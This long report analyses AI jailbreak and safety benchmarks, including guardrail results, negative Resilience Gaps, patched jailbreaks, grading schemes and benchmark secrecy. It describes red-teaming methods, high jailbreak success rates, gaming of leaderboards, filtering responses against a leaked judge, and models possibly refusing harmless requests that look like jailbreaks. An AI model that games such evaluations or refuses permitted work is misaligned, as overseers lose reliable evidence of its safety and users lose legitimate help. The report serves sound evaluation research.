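| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% | −6 to 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% | −4 to 5 |

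The large gaps for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain. LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap disappears, because it missed about four fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets. A small gap is therefore a poor reason to choose a guardrail. Young singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best at generalising, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set, and in 11.1% of its responses it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

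The margin of error on the 145 new prompts is about 8 points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result. A more serious problem is that the new prompts may be harder than the public ones. Many of the public prompts state a harmful aim openly or use well-known jailbreaks. More than half of the new ones present the request as academic research or corporate security work, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

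Some of the new prompts are barely harmful. Young's examples include a customer asking a shop to accept a late return after a death in the family, and someone asking which household chemicals people should never mix. In the two categories these examples come from, the guardrails made errors more than 84% of the time, nearly always by letting a prompt through. The labellers agreed closely, but a guardrail built to detect serious crime may be working as intended when it ignores a refund dispute.

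The study is good evidence that a model can score well on public prompts and still detect subtler ones poorly. It is much weaker evidence that publishing the prompts caused the difference, because Young measured each model on one date and the new prompts are a different kind from the old ones. Young also says the results can't prove that the models had trained on benchmark data.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer match. It takes harmful tasks from AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, and rewrites them in styles drawn from the humanities, so the two versions of a task have the same aim and differ only in form. But the rewritten tasks may also get harmful answers from a model whose developer has never seen AILuminate, so interpreting a gap between the versions would still require a comparison with earlier results or with such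 a model.

### Three models that seemed safer under attack

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, three large models gave fewer unsafe responses with jailbreaks than without, so their Resilience Gaps were negative. They were Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. One possible reason is that their developers trained them to refuse anything that looks like a familiar jailbreak, which would be close to raising scores without raising security. MLCommons lists other possible reasons and says its results can't distinguish between them.

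The negative gaps may be small. The published averages imply that the three gaps average about 2 points below zero, or further below if MiniMax M2.7, another of the five large models, had a clearly positive gap. Each model answered only 264 plain requests, so an unsafe rate near the overall 11% has a margin of error of about 4 points. If all five large models had a true gap of zero, two or three would probably show a negative gap by chance. It may be more interesting to ask why jailbreaks made so little difference to these models.

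A model that was robust to every disguise would treat a disguised request like the plain one, so its gap would be zero. There is direct evidence that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is not generally robust. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) gave it requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every plain request, but three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

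The two tests covered different harms and accessed the model through different services. Struppek and colleagues developed two of their three jailbreaks for their test, whereas MLCommons had tuned its set of jailbreaks on older models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 2. Jailbreaks that worked best on those models may have been poorly suited to their successors.

A model may respond safely to an altered prompt only because it can't decode it. Jailbreaks based on encoding produced unsafe responses only slightly more often than plain requests did, which fits this explanation. But less capable models should have the most trouble decoding, yet the three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. Testers could check by encoding harmless requests in the same way and seeing whether the model answers them.

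The judge may fail to decode a harmful response and so count a successful jailbreak as safe. The choice of requests may also have raised the unsafe rate measured without jailbreaks. The researchers used the benchmark's own judge to select practice prompts, keeping those with at least 2 unsafe answers from 12 systems and favouring those with the fewest.

If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses at random, about 12% of the prompts that all 12 systems answered safely would still receive at least two "unsafe" verdicts. If each category had about 1,000 practice prompts, that would be roughly 120 prompts, more than the 75 that the researchers shortlisted. False alarms caused by a prompt's wording would tend to recur when the benchmark sent the plain request, and might stop once a jailbreak changed the wording. The unsafe rate would then fall even though the model was no safer.

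Some of the earlier unsafe verdicts may have been mistakes. Every chosen request had drawn such verdicts for at least 2 of 12 systems, or 17%, but in the benchmark itself the judge marked only 11.08% of the responses to plain requests as unsafe. The benchmark also tested a different group of systems, which may also explain the lower rate.

Refusing prompts because they look like jailbreaks could easily produce a negative gap, since a model might refuse a request inside a jailbreak that it would have answered in plain form. This caution can be reasonable, because wrapping an ambiguous request in a jailbreak is grounds for suspicion. It would become a problem if the model also refused harmless requests in the same jailbreak, or if attackers could avoid the refusal by changing the jailbreak.

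MLCommons may test these refusals separately in future. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the explanation is doubtful. One jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues used had circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on V4-Pro every time without changes. A developer that trained its model to recognise famous jailbreaks would presumably have included that one.

The negative gaps are less suspicious than they look next to the results of an earlier release. When MLCommons tested 39 models for version 0.5, none scored as well under attack as in its ordinary safety rating. A year later, three of eight models scored better under attack. But the two versions differ too much for a before-and-after comparison, which would be needed to show that developers raised scores without raising security.

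### Repairs to known weaknesses

FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 show how a repair can improve one part of a score. The expert's universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to none, but the other four domains did not improve. A leaderboard that covered only biology would have shown a clear improvement.

Grok 4.5's improvement in biology can't have been a reaction to the published leaderboard, because FAR.AI launched it on 29 July. Timm and colleagues had already tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July. Many of the techniques were public, but the rewritten combinations were effectively a held-out test for both versions. The improvement is therefore probably real, and it may reflect a decision to deal with one of the most dangerous subjects first.

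The size of the improvement is harder to determine. The judge missed so many successes in biology that even very effective jailbreaks may have been close to the 75% threshold, and a modest improvement could have pushed all ten below it. An index from the security company F5 suggests that the improvement wasn't general. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 entered the index at the bottom in August.

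FAR.AI rewrote public jailbreaks because it expected developers to have patched the exact wording. No other source here comes as close to describing developers who raise scores without raising security, but Timm and colleagues don't report measuring whether this happened. Running the original prompts alongside the rewritten ones would have shown how much of a model's resistance depended on familiar wording. An old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so developers don't always patch even famous attacks.

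In the autumn of 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before and after a repair. SecureBio received early access on 26 October. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an updated version refused every request in the test.

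OpenAI had fixed a serious weakness before the model's release on 17 November. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so the repair added a second layer of protection. But a general repair and one aimed only at these requests would both score perfectly on the same test. Testing the model on similar requests that OpenAI hadn't seen would help show which kind of repair it was.

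### Evidence from capability leaderboards

The most direct evidence that companies select models for a leaderboard concerns general capability, not safety. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking users to vote for the better of two anonymous responses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed the paper's conclusion that the site's policies were unfair.

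Reporting only the best of many scores raises the result even if the versions are equally good. If each score is the version's true score plus an independent random error that follows a bell curve, the highest score among 27 equally good versions will on average be too high by about two standard deviations of that error. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of any gain from choosing among them would have been real.

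Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of data from the Arena. Training on more of this data raised a model's win rate on a test resembling the Arena from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did not improve its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is close to what we would expect if developers can raise scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure, although MMLU measures a different skill and so isn't a matched held-out test.

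Developers have fewer chances to select results this way on safety leaderboards. FAR.AI tested released models through their developers' paid services, and MLCommons chose open-weight models largely by their number of downloads. A developer can't submit 27 versions to either and hide 26 of the results. It can still practise on public material, including the AILuminate prompts from which MLCommons took its requests. The Arena case shows that companies will choose models with a ranking in mind when they can, but it is only indirect evidence about how they treat safety tests.

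An older criticism is that safety scores can rise without anyone trying to raise them. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across many models. Many of the scores rose with capability, so a company could present capability gains as progress in safety. Cisco repeated the criticism in 2026 when discussing HarmBench, AILuminate and another widely used benchmark.

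Later evidence suggests that it applies less well to jailbreak resistance. In the competition data that Davies presented, the two were only weakly correlated. General capability also probably doesn't explain the large differences between the flagship models that FAR.AI tested. Developers' work on safeguards is a better explanation, whether or not they had a leaderboard in mind.

### Why patching known attacks is real security work

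A known jailbreak takes the least effort to use, so a developer has good reason to block it first. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the public jailbreak took about 15 minutes to use, while the other two took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop. Blocking the public one would have stopped people who can only copy what others have posted. It would also have tripled the time needed for the easiest attack still available, but for a skilled attacker that is a delay of only about half an hour.

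Fixes for known jailbreaks can also stop new variants. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's jailbreaks, most of which were rewritten versions of public techniques. If Anthropic and OpenAI had blocked only the familiar wording, some of the rewritten versions should have worked. This is some of the best evidence against the charge that developers raise scores without raising security, at least for these two developers, although it covers only static attacks.

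Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Anthropic introduced its system of filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered safeguards with ChatGPT Agent that July. Davies says testers at the UK AI Security Institute found attacks on both companies' systems, reported them and worked with the companies to fix them. The institute's testers came to need longer to find a jailbreak, which is a security gain from this kind of work, but nobody has measured how much of it came from individual patches and how much from new filters or training.

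FAR.AI wants developers to respond to its test. In its Minimal Standard, it asks them to resist a set of common techniques and their combinations, and it recommends turning each newly discovered jailbreak into a template for further testing. A developer who follows this advice only to climb the ranking will still block many attacks that real people use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that FAR.AI withheld some attacks, which makes it harder to score well by preparing only for the published techniques.

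Patching has limits. A developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working. A published test also shows attackers which weaknesses the developer has probably fixed, whereas a quiet repair does not.

### How far the evidence goes

| Evidence | Results before and after | Comparable held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
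| Ten guardrail models | No | New prompts, but of a different kind |
| Negative Resilience Gaps | No | No |
| Grok 4.3 and 4.5 | Two versions, both tested before the leaderboard's launch | Yes, in effect, and resistance improved in biology |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, before and after a private report | The result comes from the same test both times |

Researchers have shown that some guardrails do far worse on subtle prompts than on public ones, that a developer can strengthen one domain without the others, and that companies chose among private versions of their models for a capability leaderboard. The claim that developers deliberately raise AI safety scores without improving security is still an inference from their incentives and from what happened with capability scores. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are evidence that not every developer does this.

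Gray Swan could readily make the missing comparison with its private chemical and biological misuse tests, which it has run on 54 models. If it published a random half of the attacks and kept testing new models on both halves, a growing difference between the two scores would show how much of the improvement was limited to the published attacks.

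## What users and buyers read into a published score

In FAR.AI's test of Claude Fable 5, none of 1,500 jailbreaks, built from a fixed toolkit and not adapted to the model, worked on three quarters of the requests in any of five domains, according to one automated judge. A leaderboard shortens this to a rank or a minimum price, and a reader may shorten it again to "secure". Each step makes the result easier to use but drops some of its conditions. In the notation of the first section, people forget about A in S(x, A) and treat the score as R(x).

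### Conflicting labels for one password

Most password meters show users only a word and a coloured bar, without the conditions behind the rating. De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan tested 13 meters from 11 services, including three versions of Microsoft's, on nearly four million passwords. Twitter's meter rated "football#1" perfect, while Dropbox's rated it very weak. PayPal's meter rated "Paypal01" strong, while Skype's rated it poor.

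Some of the disagreement between meters comes from their scales, since Skype had three labels and Twitter had six. But no two of the 11 services used the same meter, and only Dropbox explained its design. Users therefore couldn't tell which attacker a "strong" password was supposed to resist. The researchers urged sites to at least explain what their labels meant.

A meter could also look excellent or poor depending on the passwords used to test it. FedEx's meter gave high ratings to at most 1% of the passwords in each of six lists of common and leaked passwords. The researchers then made a new list of 121,792 by capitalising common passwords and adding digits and symbols. FedEx's meter rated 60.9% of these very strong and another 9.0% strong. It compared only the whole password with its list of bad ones, so it missed common words with a symbol added.

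In the thesis *A Large-Scale Evaluation of High-Impact Password Strength Meters*, de Carné de Carnavalet (2014) extended the tests to 21 meters, including those in four password managers, and again found weak passwords with top ratings. The services may have replaced these meters since, and the tests didn't involve users. De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan expected conflicting labels to confuse people or give them a false sense of security, but said that only a large user study could show whether they did.

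#### What people already believe

In *Do Users' Perceptions of Password Security Match Reality?* (2016), Ur and colleagues asked 165 people to compare pairs of passwords, then checked their answers against how easily cracking tools would guess each one. People were right about most of the features that make a password stronger, but they made serious mistakes about digits, keyboard patterns and common phrases. They overestimated how much strength digits add and underestimated how early an attacker would try a familiar phrase. "ieatkale88" would take about four billion times as many guesses as "iloveyou88", although the two look much alike.

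Participants also had very different ideas of how attackers guess passwords. Ur and colleagues suggest this may explain why people who can recognise a strong password still choose predictable ones.

The study measured people's own judgments, so it can't show how they interpret a meter's label. It does suggest that a bad label would do the most damage when it confirms a mistake people already make. Many people overestimate how much a digit at the end strengthens a password, so they may be less likely to doubt a meter that gives extra points for one than a meter that gives a plain dictionary word a high rating.

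### How MLCommons turns a rate into a grade

MLCommons gives AI systems one of five grades. The top grade, Excellent, requires that no more than 0.1% of responses be unsafe. For the other four, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses the ratio

system's unsafe-response rate / reference system's unsafe-response rate.

A system gets a grade of Very Good for a ratio of up to 0.5, Good for between 0.5 and 1.5, Fair for 1.5 to just under 3, and Poor for 3 or more. If a system gives unsafe responses 25% of the time and the reference does so 20% of the time, the ratio is 1.25 and the grade is Good. The table shows the grades the same system would get against other references.

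| Reference system's unsafe rate | Ratio for a system at 25% | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | Poor |
| 10% | 2.5 | Fair |
| 20% | 1.25 | Good |
| 50% | 0.5 | Very Good |

Two systems with the same grade can also have very different rates of unsafe responses. If the reference rate is 20%, Good covers rates from just above 10% to just below 30%, so one Good system may give nearly three times as many unsafe responses as another. But systems at 29% and 31% would get different grades.

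The results page for an earlier release, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, grades systems Good if 7.7% to 23.1% of their responses were unsafe and Fair if 23.1% to 46.3% were, which under these ratios implies a reference of about 15.4%. A buyer who saw only the word "Good" might not guess that the system could have responded unsafely more than one time in five. None of the 39 systems did better than Good under attack, and 35 got a lower grade than they had without jailbreaks. The other four may still have become less safe, because a system can go from 8% to 23% unsafe responses and still be graded Good, and one already graded Poor can't drop any further.

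#### Who the reference is

The reference for version 1.0 is the second-best of the smaller, "accessible" systems on plain requests. Only three accessible systems completed the test, so the reference is the middle one. Its ratio to itself is 1, so on plain requests it must get a Good unless it is safe enough for an Excellent.

MLCommons had selected ten systems, but two dropped out after a hosting service changed which models it offered. If either was an accessible system, its absence either made the grades more generous or had no effect. Adding a system to that group can only lower the second-lowest unsafe rate, which is the reference rate, or leave it unchanged, and a lower reference rate gives every other system a higher ratio.

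The reference can also change between releases. MLCommons' general safety benchmark used a composite of the two best "accessible" systems, which then meant those with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The limit for the jailbreak test is 31 billion. If small models become safer, an unchanged system could fall from Good to Fair. A buyer comparing grades from two releases could wrongly conclude that the system had become less safe.

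There are good reasons to grade this way. The researchers chose requests that had already drawn unsafe responses, so a 25% rate in the test doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary conversations go wrong, but a buyer could easily read the bare percentage that way. Comparing a system with a model that anyone can download also shows whether an expensive product is any safer than a free one.

A grade based on how a product compares with other systems doesn't show whether the product is safe enough. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the grade Good as a "competitive" level of safety in one place and the "minimum acceptable" level in another. The comparison can support the first description, but the second requires a judgment about how much harm is tolerable, which depends on what the buyer wants to do with the system.

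The Excellent grade avoids the problem with the reference but is very hard to earn. Each system in version 1.0 answered 264 plain requests, so a single unsafe verdict rules out that grade. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of safe responses, independently of one another, a perfectly safe system would have about a 7% chance of earning an Excellent on those requests.

### A grade, a price and a chance per attempt

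FAR.AI publishes a cost in dollars, and Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. A buyer can understand both numbers without training, but they measure different things than a grade does and leave out different things.

| Form of score | What a buyer can learn | What a buyer can't learn from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" (MLCommons) | The system is roughly as safe as a small open-weight model on the same requests | How often it responds unsafely, or whether that is acceptable |
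| "$58" or "more than $14,000" (FAR.AI) | How much random search with one toolkit costs before it finds a reusable jailbreak | What an adaptive attacker would pay, or what it costs to use a jailbreak someone else has found |
| "1.4%" (Gray Swan) | How often one attempt of the tested kind succeeds | How many attempts attackers will make, or how much harm each success would do |

The price is the easiest of the three to misread, because it looks like a market price. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that "every frontier AI model has a price to break", but warns that its figures aren't market prices. The figures cover only weapons and cyberattacks, so a bank worried about a chatbot revealing customers' details would learn little from them.

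A success rate per attempt is more useful to a buyer who knows roughly how many attacks to expect. If a service received 10,000 attempts a month like those in Gray Swan's chemical test, a rate of 1.4% would mean about 140 successful attacks and a rate of 5.7% about 570. These estimates may not hold for longer conversations, which may not resemble the tested attempts. Cisco suggests that organisations manually review any model whose success rates for single-message and longer attacks differ by more than 15 percentage points.

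A model can also score well because the test left out the attacks that matter. A buyer who saw only DeepSeek-V4-Pro's negative Resilience Gap, and not the results of Struppek and colleagues, might have concluded that jailbreaks weren't a problem for this model.

### Caveats beside intended uses

Publishers know that people may read too much into their scores, and most state the limits plainly. But they also encourage people to use the scores for decisions that are difficult to make given those limits.

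From the beginning, MLCommons has aimed at readers without technical training. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), MLCommons founder Peter Mattson described the grades as "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". According to the same article, the grades measure relative rather than absolute safety. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a further simplification, a risk label intended to support procurement and corporate governance, and invited organisations to start using its benchmarks and labels when assessing vendors.

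The judge in version 0.5 of the jailbreak test wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses and missed 17.1% of unsafe ones. MLCommons called these error rates unsuitable for high-stakes decisions, yet listed auditors, policymakers and organisations deploying AI among those who should use the benchmark. It planned to lower the error rates for version 1.0, but that version's measured false-alarm rate was higher, at 37.9%. The two false-alarm figures may come from samples of different difficulty.

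| Score | Proposed use | Publisher's caveat |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate safety grades (MLCommons) | Informing purchasers, consumers and policymakers | A good grade does not mean that a system is "risk free" |
| Jailbreak Benchmark v0.5 (MLCommons) | Decisions by organisations deploying AI, auditors and policymakers | Error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions" |
| AI Security Leaderboard and Minimal Standard (FAR.AI) | A requirement in public procurement, based on the Minimal Standard | "A floor, not a clean bill of health" |
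| Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | Choosing a model | The first version is "just a starting point" |

FAR.AI's proposal is easier to reconcile with its caveat than the table may suggest. A government that refuses to buy models below a minimum standard is relying on their failures, and a confirmed failure is good evidence of a weakness. It would be a mistake, though, to treat every model that passes as secure. MLCommons makes the same distinction on the results page for its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, where it warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal problems but can't establish safety. The wording is unfortunate, because in medicine a test's negative predictive value measures how reliable an all-clear is, and MLCommons is warning readers not to rely on one.

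That page also names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified but are missing because their providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. A buyer who looked only at the grades wouldn't know whether a missing system had done badly, or whether anyone had tested it.

Another limit affects nearly every business that buys a model to build a product. MLCommons treats any change to a system's configuration, including its standing instructions or temperature, as creating a different system. A company that adds its own instructions and connects the model to its own documents is therefore no longer using the system that earned the grade, and its version may be more or less safe. The same is true of an open-weight model in the Safety Index if the company adds a safety filter.

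Advertising can omit more of the conditions. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a company that quotes its grade to state the system, the language, the benchmark and its version, and the date it looked up the result. They also forbid companies to publicise unofficial results or compare a grade with scores from other benchmarks. These rules are sensible, and stricter than any the websites in the 2014 study had to follow. But a company doesn't have to say which hazards the test covered, how often its system responded unsafely, or that the grade is relative to a reference.

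### Evidence of use in 2025 and 2026

There is little public evidence of how buyers and regulators use these scores. The announcements above describe what publishers hope will happen, but they don't document a company losing a contract because of a low grade or a regulator accepting a leaderboard result as proof of compliance.

In *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compares eight AI companies using scores from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. Two of the companies have no score because the leaderboard hadn't tested their models. Grok-4 averages 0.84 out of 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 0.97, which makes the difference look modest. On the HarmBench requests alone, Grok-4 scored 0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92. Grok-4's average was pulled up by the other four tests, one of which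 measures social bias, because it scored at least 0.92 on each. The institute published all five scores beside the average, so a careful reader can see Grok-4's weakness on HarmBench, but anyone who copied only the average would leave it out.

News coverage can drop conditions too. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), published on 2 December 2026, reported on a tracker that is probably the one Gray Swan launched the day before. The article's summary refers to differences in how models behave "as autonomous agents", but the headline leaves that condition out. This single headline can't show how the press generally treats such scores or what readers took from it.

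Research on passwords can't show how companies read AI safety scores. Someone choosing a password sees a label for a few seconds and usually has other things to do. A company buying an AI system may have months, a security team, access to the technical report and the option of running its own tests. It may also have a purchasing officer who needs a single grade to put on a form. To find out whether those resources or the need for a single grade matters more, researchers would have to study real purchases, for example by giving buyers the same result as a grade, a price or a percentage and comparing which systems they choose.

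## Ways to keep a published score informative

Once people know what a test contains, they can prepare for it, and a buyer then learns less from a good result. To slow this down, a publisher can change the test regularly, keep parts of it secret, use a stronger attacker, or claim less based on the result. Each of these has drawbacks, and none protects a score against every problem.

### Changing the test as people adapt

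When password composition rules are fixed, many people satisfy them in the same way. In *Diversify to Survive*, Segreti, Melicher and colleagues (2017) tested rules that change as people create passwords. When a pattern becomes too common, the site stops accepting it, and later users have to choose another. In an online experiment with 2,619 participants, a well-configured policy based on password structure made passwords significantly stronger with little or no loss of usability. The researchers also designed feedback to guide people to a password that the current rules would accept.

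Earlier data suggest how much a limit on repeated password structures could achieve. In the 2012 comparison of seven password policies by Kelley and colleagues, 13 structures accounted for half of the 3,000 passwords created under the plain eight-character policy. If the site had stopped accepting each structure after ten uses, those 13 would have covered at most 130 passwords instead of about 1,500. An attacker would have had to try many more structures to open the same number of accounts.

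A limit on structures restricts only the order of letters, digits and symbols. Someone who can't have "Monkey12" may switch to "12Monkey", and attackers can learn that habit once enough examples leak. The site also has to store a count of the structures in use, and that count would help a thief who stole it along with the passwords. Only a longer study in which attackers also adapt could show how long the advantage lasts.

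AI testers can renew their attacks in a similar way. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the JBDistill benchmark regenerates its prompts so that models are less likely to have trained on them, and SORRY-Bench controls access to its data and releases it in versions. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attackers and defenders develop new tools. New prompts can reveal that a developer trained a model on the old ones. But if a program generates them from the same list of techniques, they won't show how the model performs against a technique that isn't on the list.

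Renewal also makes it harder to compare results over time. Suppose a new model resists 90% of last year's attacks and 75% of this year's. The new attacks may be harder, or the developer may have prepared for the old ones. To find out, testers can run both sets on a model finished before last year's test came out. If that model falls from 70% to 55%, the new attacks are probably just harder. If it falls only from 70% to 65%, and the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by about the same amount, about 10 points of the new model's drop come from preparation. Open-weight models are convenient for this comparison because a downloaded copy never changes.

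### Keeping the test secret

MLCommons publishes its methods and main results but keeps many details of its jailbreak test for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

| Part of the test | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The categories of attack and the average result for each | Which attacks represent each category, the code, and the transformed requests |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring criteria and measured error rates | The models inside it, their instructions, and the rules for combining their verdicts |
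| Results | Each system's grade and Resilience Gap; results for each hazard, averaged over all systems | Each system's results by hazard or by category of attack |

MLCommons withholds the attacks for two main reasons. People could use them to misuse AI systems, particularly open-weight ones, which nobody can repair centrally. Developers could also prepare for those exact attacks without making their systems more robust in general. MLCommons treated each decision to release material as irreversible and considered the worst harm that could realistically follow.

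The judge also needs to be kept from developers. McGregor and colleagues point out that a developer with a copy could use it to filter a system's responses and get a perfect score. The filter would block everything the judge counts as unsafe, so the only unsafe responses left would be the ones the judge misses. On MLCommons' labelled sample, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses, so the filter might still let through about one unsafe response in six without affecting the score.

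MLCommons withholds each system's results by hazard because it has decided to publish them only with margins of error, and it can't yet calculate margins that include the judge's mistakes. It expects to publish each system's results for child sexual exploitation in future, because child-safety experts said these results would help organisations that respond to it. For weapons of mass harm, it expects to publish at most averages over all systems.

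The case for open tests is also strong. JailbreakBench requires researchers who submit results to share their attacks so others can repeat the work. Outsiders can also find mistakes in material they can read. Chouldechova and colleagues could object to the question about dating apps only because it was in a published set of harmful requests. Such mistakes may go unnoticed for years in a secret test. The false-alarm rate MLCommons measured for its judge doesn't fit the unsafe-response rates it published, and outsiders would need access to the responses to find out why.

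Controlled access can replace some of this scrutiny. So far, one of MLCommons' member organisations has reviewed the attacks under such access. A reviewer from outside the consortium would be more independent.

Secrecy can fail even if nobody leaks the test. A closed model normally runs on computers that its developer controls, so testing it means sending the attacks to the developer. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but whether this works depends partly on what developers do with the prompts they receive. A tester can ask developers not to keep the prompts, or use new prompts in each round. Without such measures, a developer's later results on a secret test are less trustworthy than its first.

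A publisher could also release old items after replacing them. Outsiders could then check whether the requests were harmful and the judge was right, though only after people had relied on the results. Some of the old attacks might still work on models in use, so the publisher might have to limit the release to vetted researchers.

### Scoring benchmarks for longevity

McGregor and colleagues' BenchRisk project scores AI benchmarks on how well they guard against problems like these. The researchers read the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, along with 196 possible countermeasures. They then scored each benchmark from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including longevity, or whether its results will stay reliable over time.

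To calculate a score, experts give each possible failure a severity between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and the risk is severity times likelihood. For example, a benchmark's longevity suffers if developers can run it as often as they like. This failure has a severity of 0.8, so its risk starts at 0.8. AILuminate restricts testing on demand, which the experts estimated cuts the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points for the reduction. WinoGrande, a public benchmark of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns no points for this failure. The effects of countermeasures multiply, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter. BenchRisk adds up the points for each quality and converts the total to a 100-point scale.

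Most benchmarks scored poorly on longevity. AILuminate scored 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28. Twenty of the 26 scored 11 or less, and six of those scored zero. McGregor and colleagues think the low scores reflect academic researchers' goals rather than poor design, since academics are strongly encouraged to publish their data.

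ARC-AGI also has a public version, which scored 9 for longevity. The two versions were within seven points of each other on the other four qualities. BenchRisk awards points for the countermeasures a benchmark adopts, not for what later happens to its results, so the comparison shows how much weight BenchRisk gives to secrecy but not whether secrecy works.

The researchers looked for such evidence by comparing how quickly AI systems improved on seven benchmarks that were at least a year old and had a human result for comparison. Systems improved relatively little on the private ARC-AGI puzzles between 2019 and mid-2024, and faster on the other six benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues consider the sample far too small to support a conclusion. The ARC-AGI puzzles may also have been harder for the AI systems of the time.

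The scores depend on expert judgment throughout, including how severe each failure is and whether a benchmark has really adopted a countermeasure. When five of the researchers separately assessed BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 countermeasures. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect, which they describe as moderate. At least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate, the benchmark with the highest score, but at least one also worked on BBQ, which scored zero for longevity.

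McGregor and colleagues expect benchmark creators to replace these scores with their own assessments, which should be more accurate because creators know details that outsiders don't. BenchRisk won't require evidence for these assessments, so a creator could raise a benchmark's score by claiming a countermeasure that the benchmark doesn't use. BenchRisk could then develop the same problem it was designed to measure.

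The researchers recommend secrecy only for benchmarks that people will use to make real decisions, such as whether a system is safe enough for a particular job. Public tests still help scientists compare methods and see where a model fails.

### Using stronger attackers

Renewing a test and keeping it secret make it harder to prepare for, but the attacker in the test may still be weaker than real attackers. Password testers can run several cracking methods and score each password by the method that guesses it first. AI testers can likewise try several attacks for each request and count the request as broken if any of them succeeds.

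Reporting only the most successful attack understates how many requests an attacker could break by combining attacks. Suppose one attack breaks requests 1 to 20 out of 100, and another breaks requests 15 to 40. The second attack has a success rate of 26%, but someone who uses both will break 40% of the requests, with up to twice the effort.

Taking the worst of many results can also exaggerate a weakness. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and testers try each one on a separate random sample of 100 requests, the highest of the ten measured rates will average about 15%. Testers can correct for this by repeating the most successful attack on new requests. Chatbot Arena had the opposite problem, because companies could publish the best of several results.

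A test with several attacks is still weak if all of them are fixed, since adaptive attackers have broken defences that stopped nearly every fixed attack. But adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, which is why Timm and colleagues left them out. Testers who can run them on only a few requests face a lot of uncertainty even when the model does well. If an adaptive attacker fails on all 20 requests in a random sample, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

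The result also depends on when the attacker stops. Testers can show this by reporting the success rate at several budgets, as in this invented example.

| Budget per request | System A, requests broken | System B, requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | 6% |
| $10 | 9% | 10% |
| $100 | 30% | 14% |
| $1,000 | 55% | 16% |

System A is safer against someone who spends a dollar per request, and System B is much safer against someone who spends a hundred dollars. A publisher that reported only one row could make either system look safer. The top row matters most to a buyer worried about casual misuse, and the bottom row to one worried about a well-funded group.

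The shape of the curve is useful too. System A's rate is still rising at $1,000, so the test, like Jain and colleagues' contests, stopped too early to show how high the rate could go. System B's curve has nearly levelled off, but that may only mean that this attacker has no other effective methods, and a better attacking model could make the curve rise again. Because prices change, a publisher should report the number of attempts or the amount of computation as well as the cost in dollars.

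### Claiming less

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard instead limits what a good result means. To meet it, a model must have safeguards that prevent any known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds from reliably getting practical help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails lacks publicly known defences that several leading developers already use. They don't claim that a model that passes is secure, because the standard leaves out many attacks and harms.

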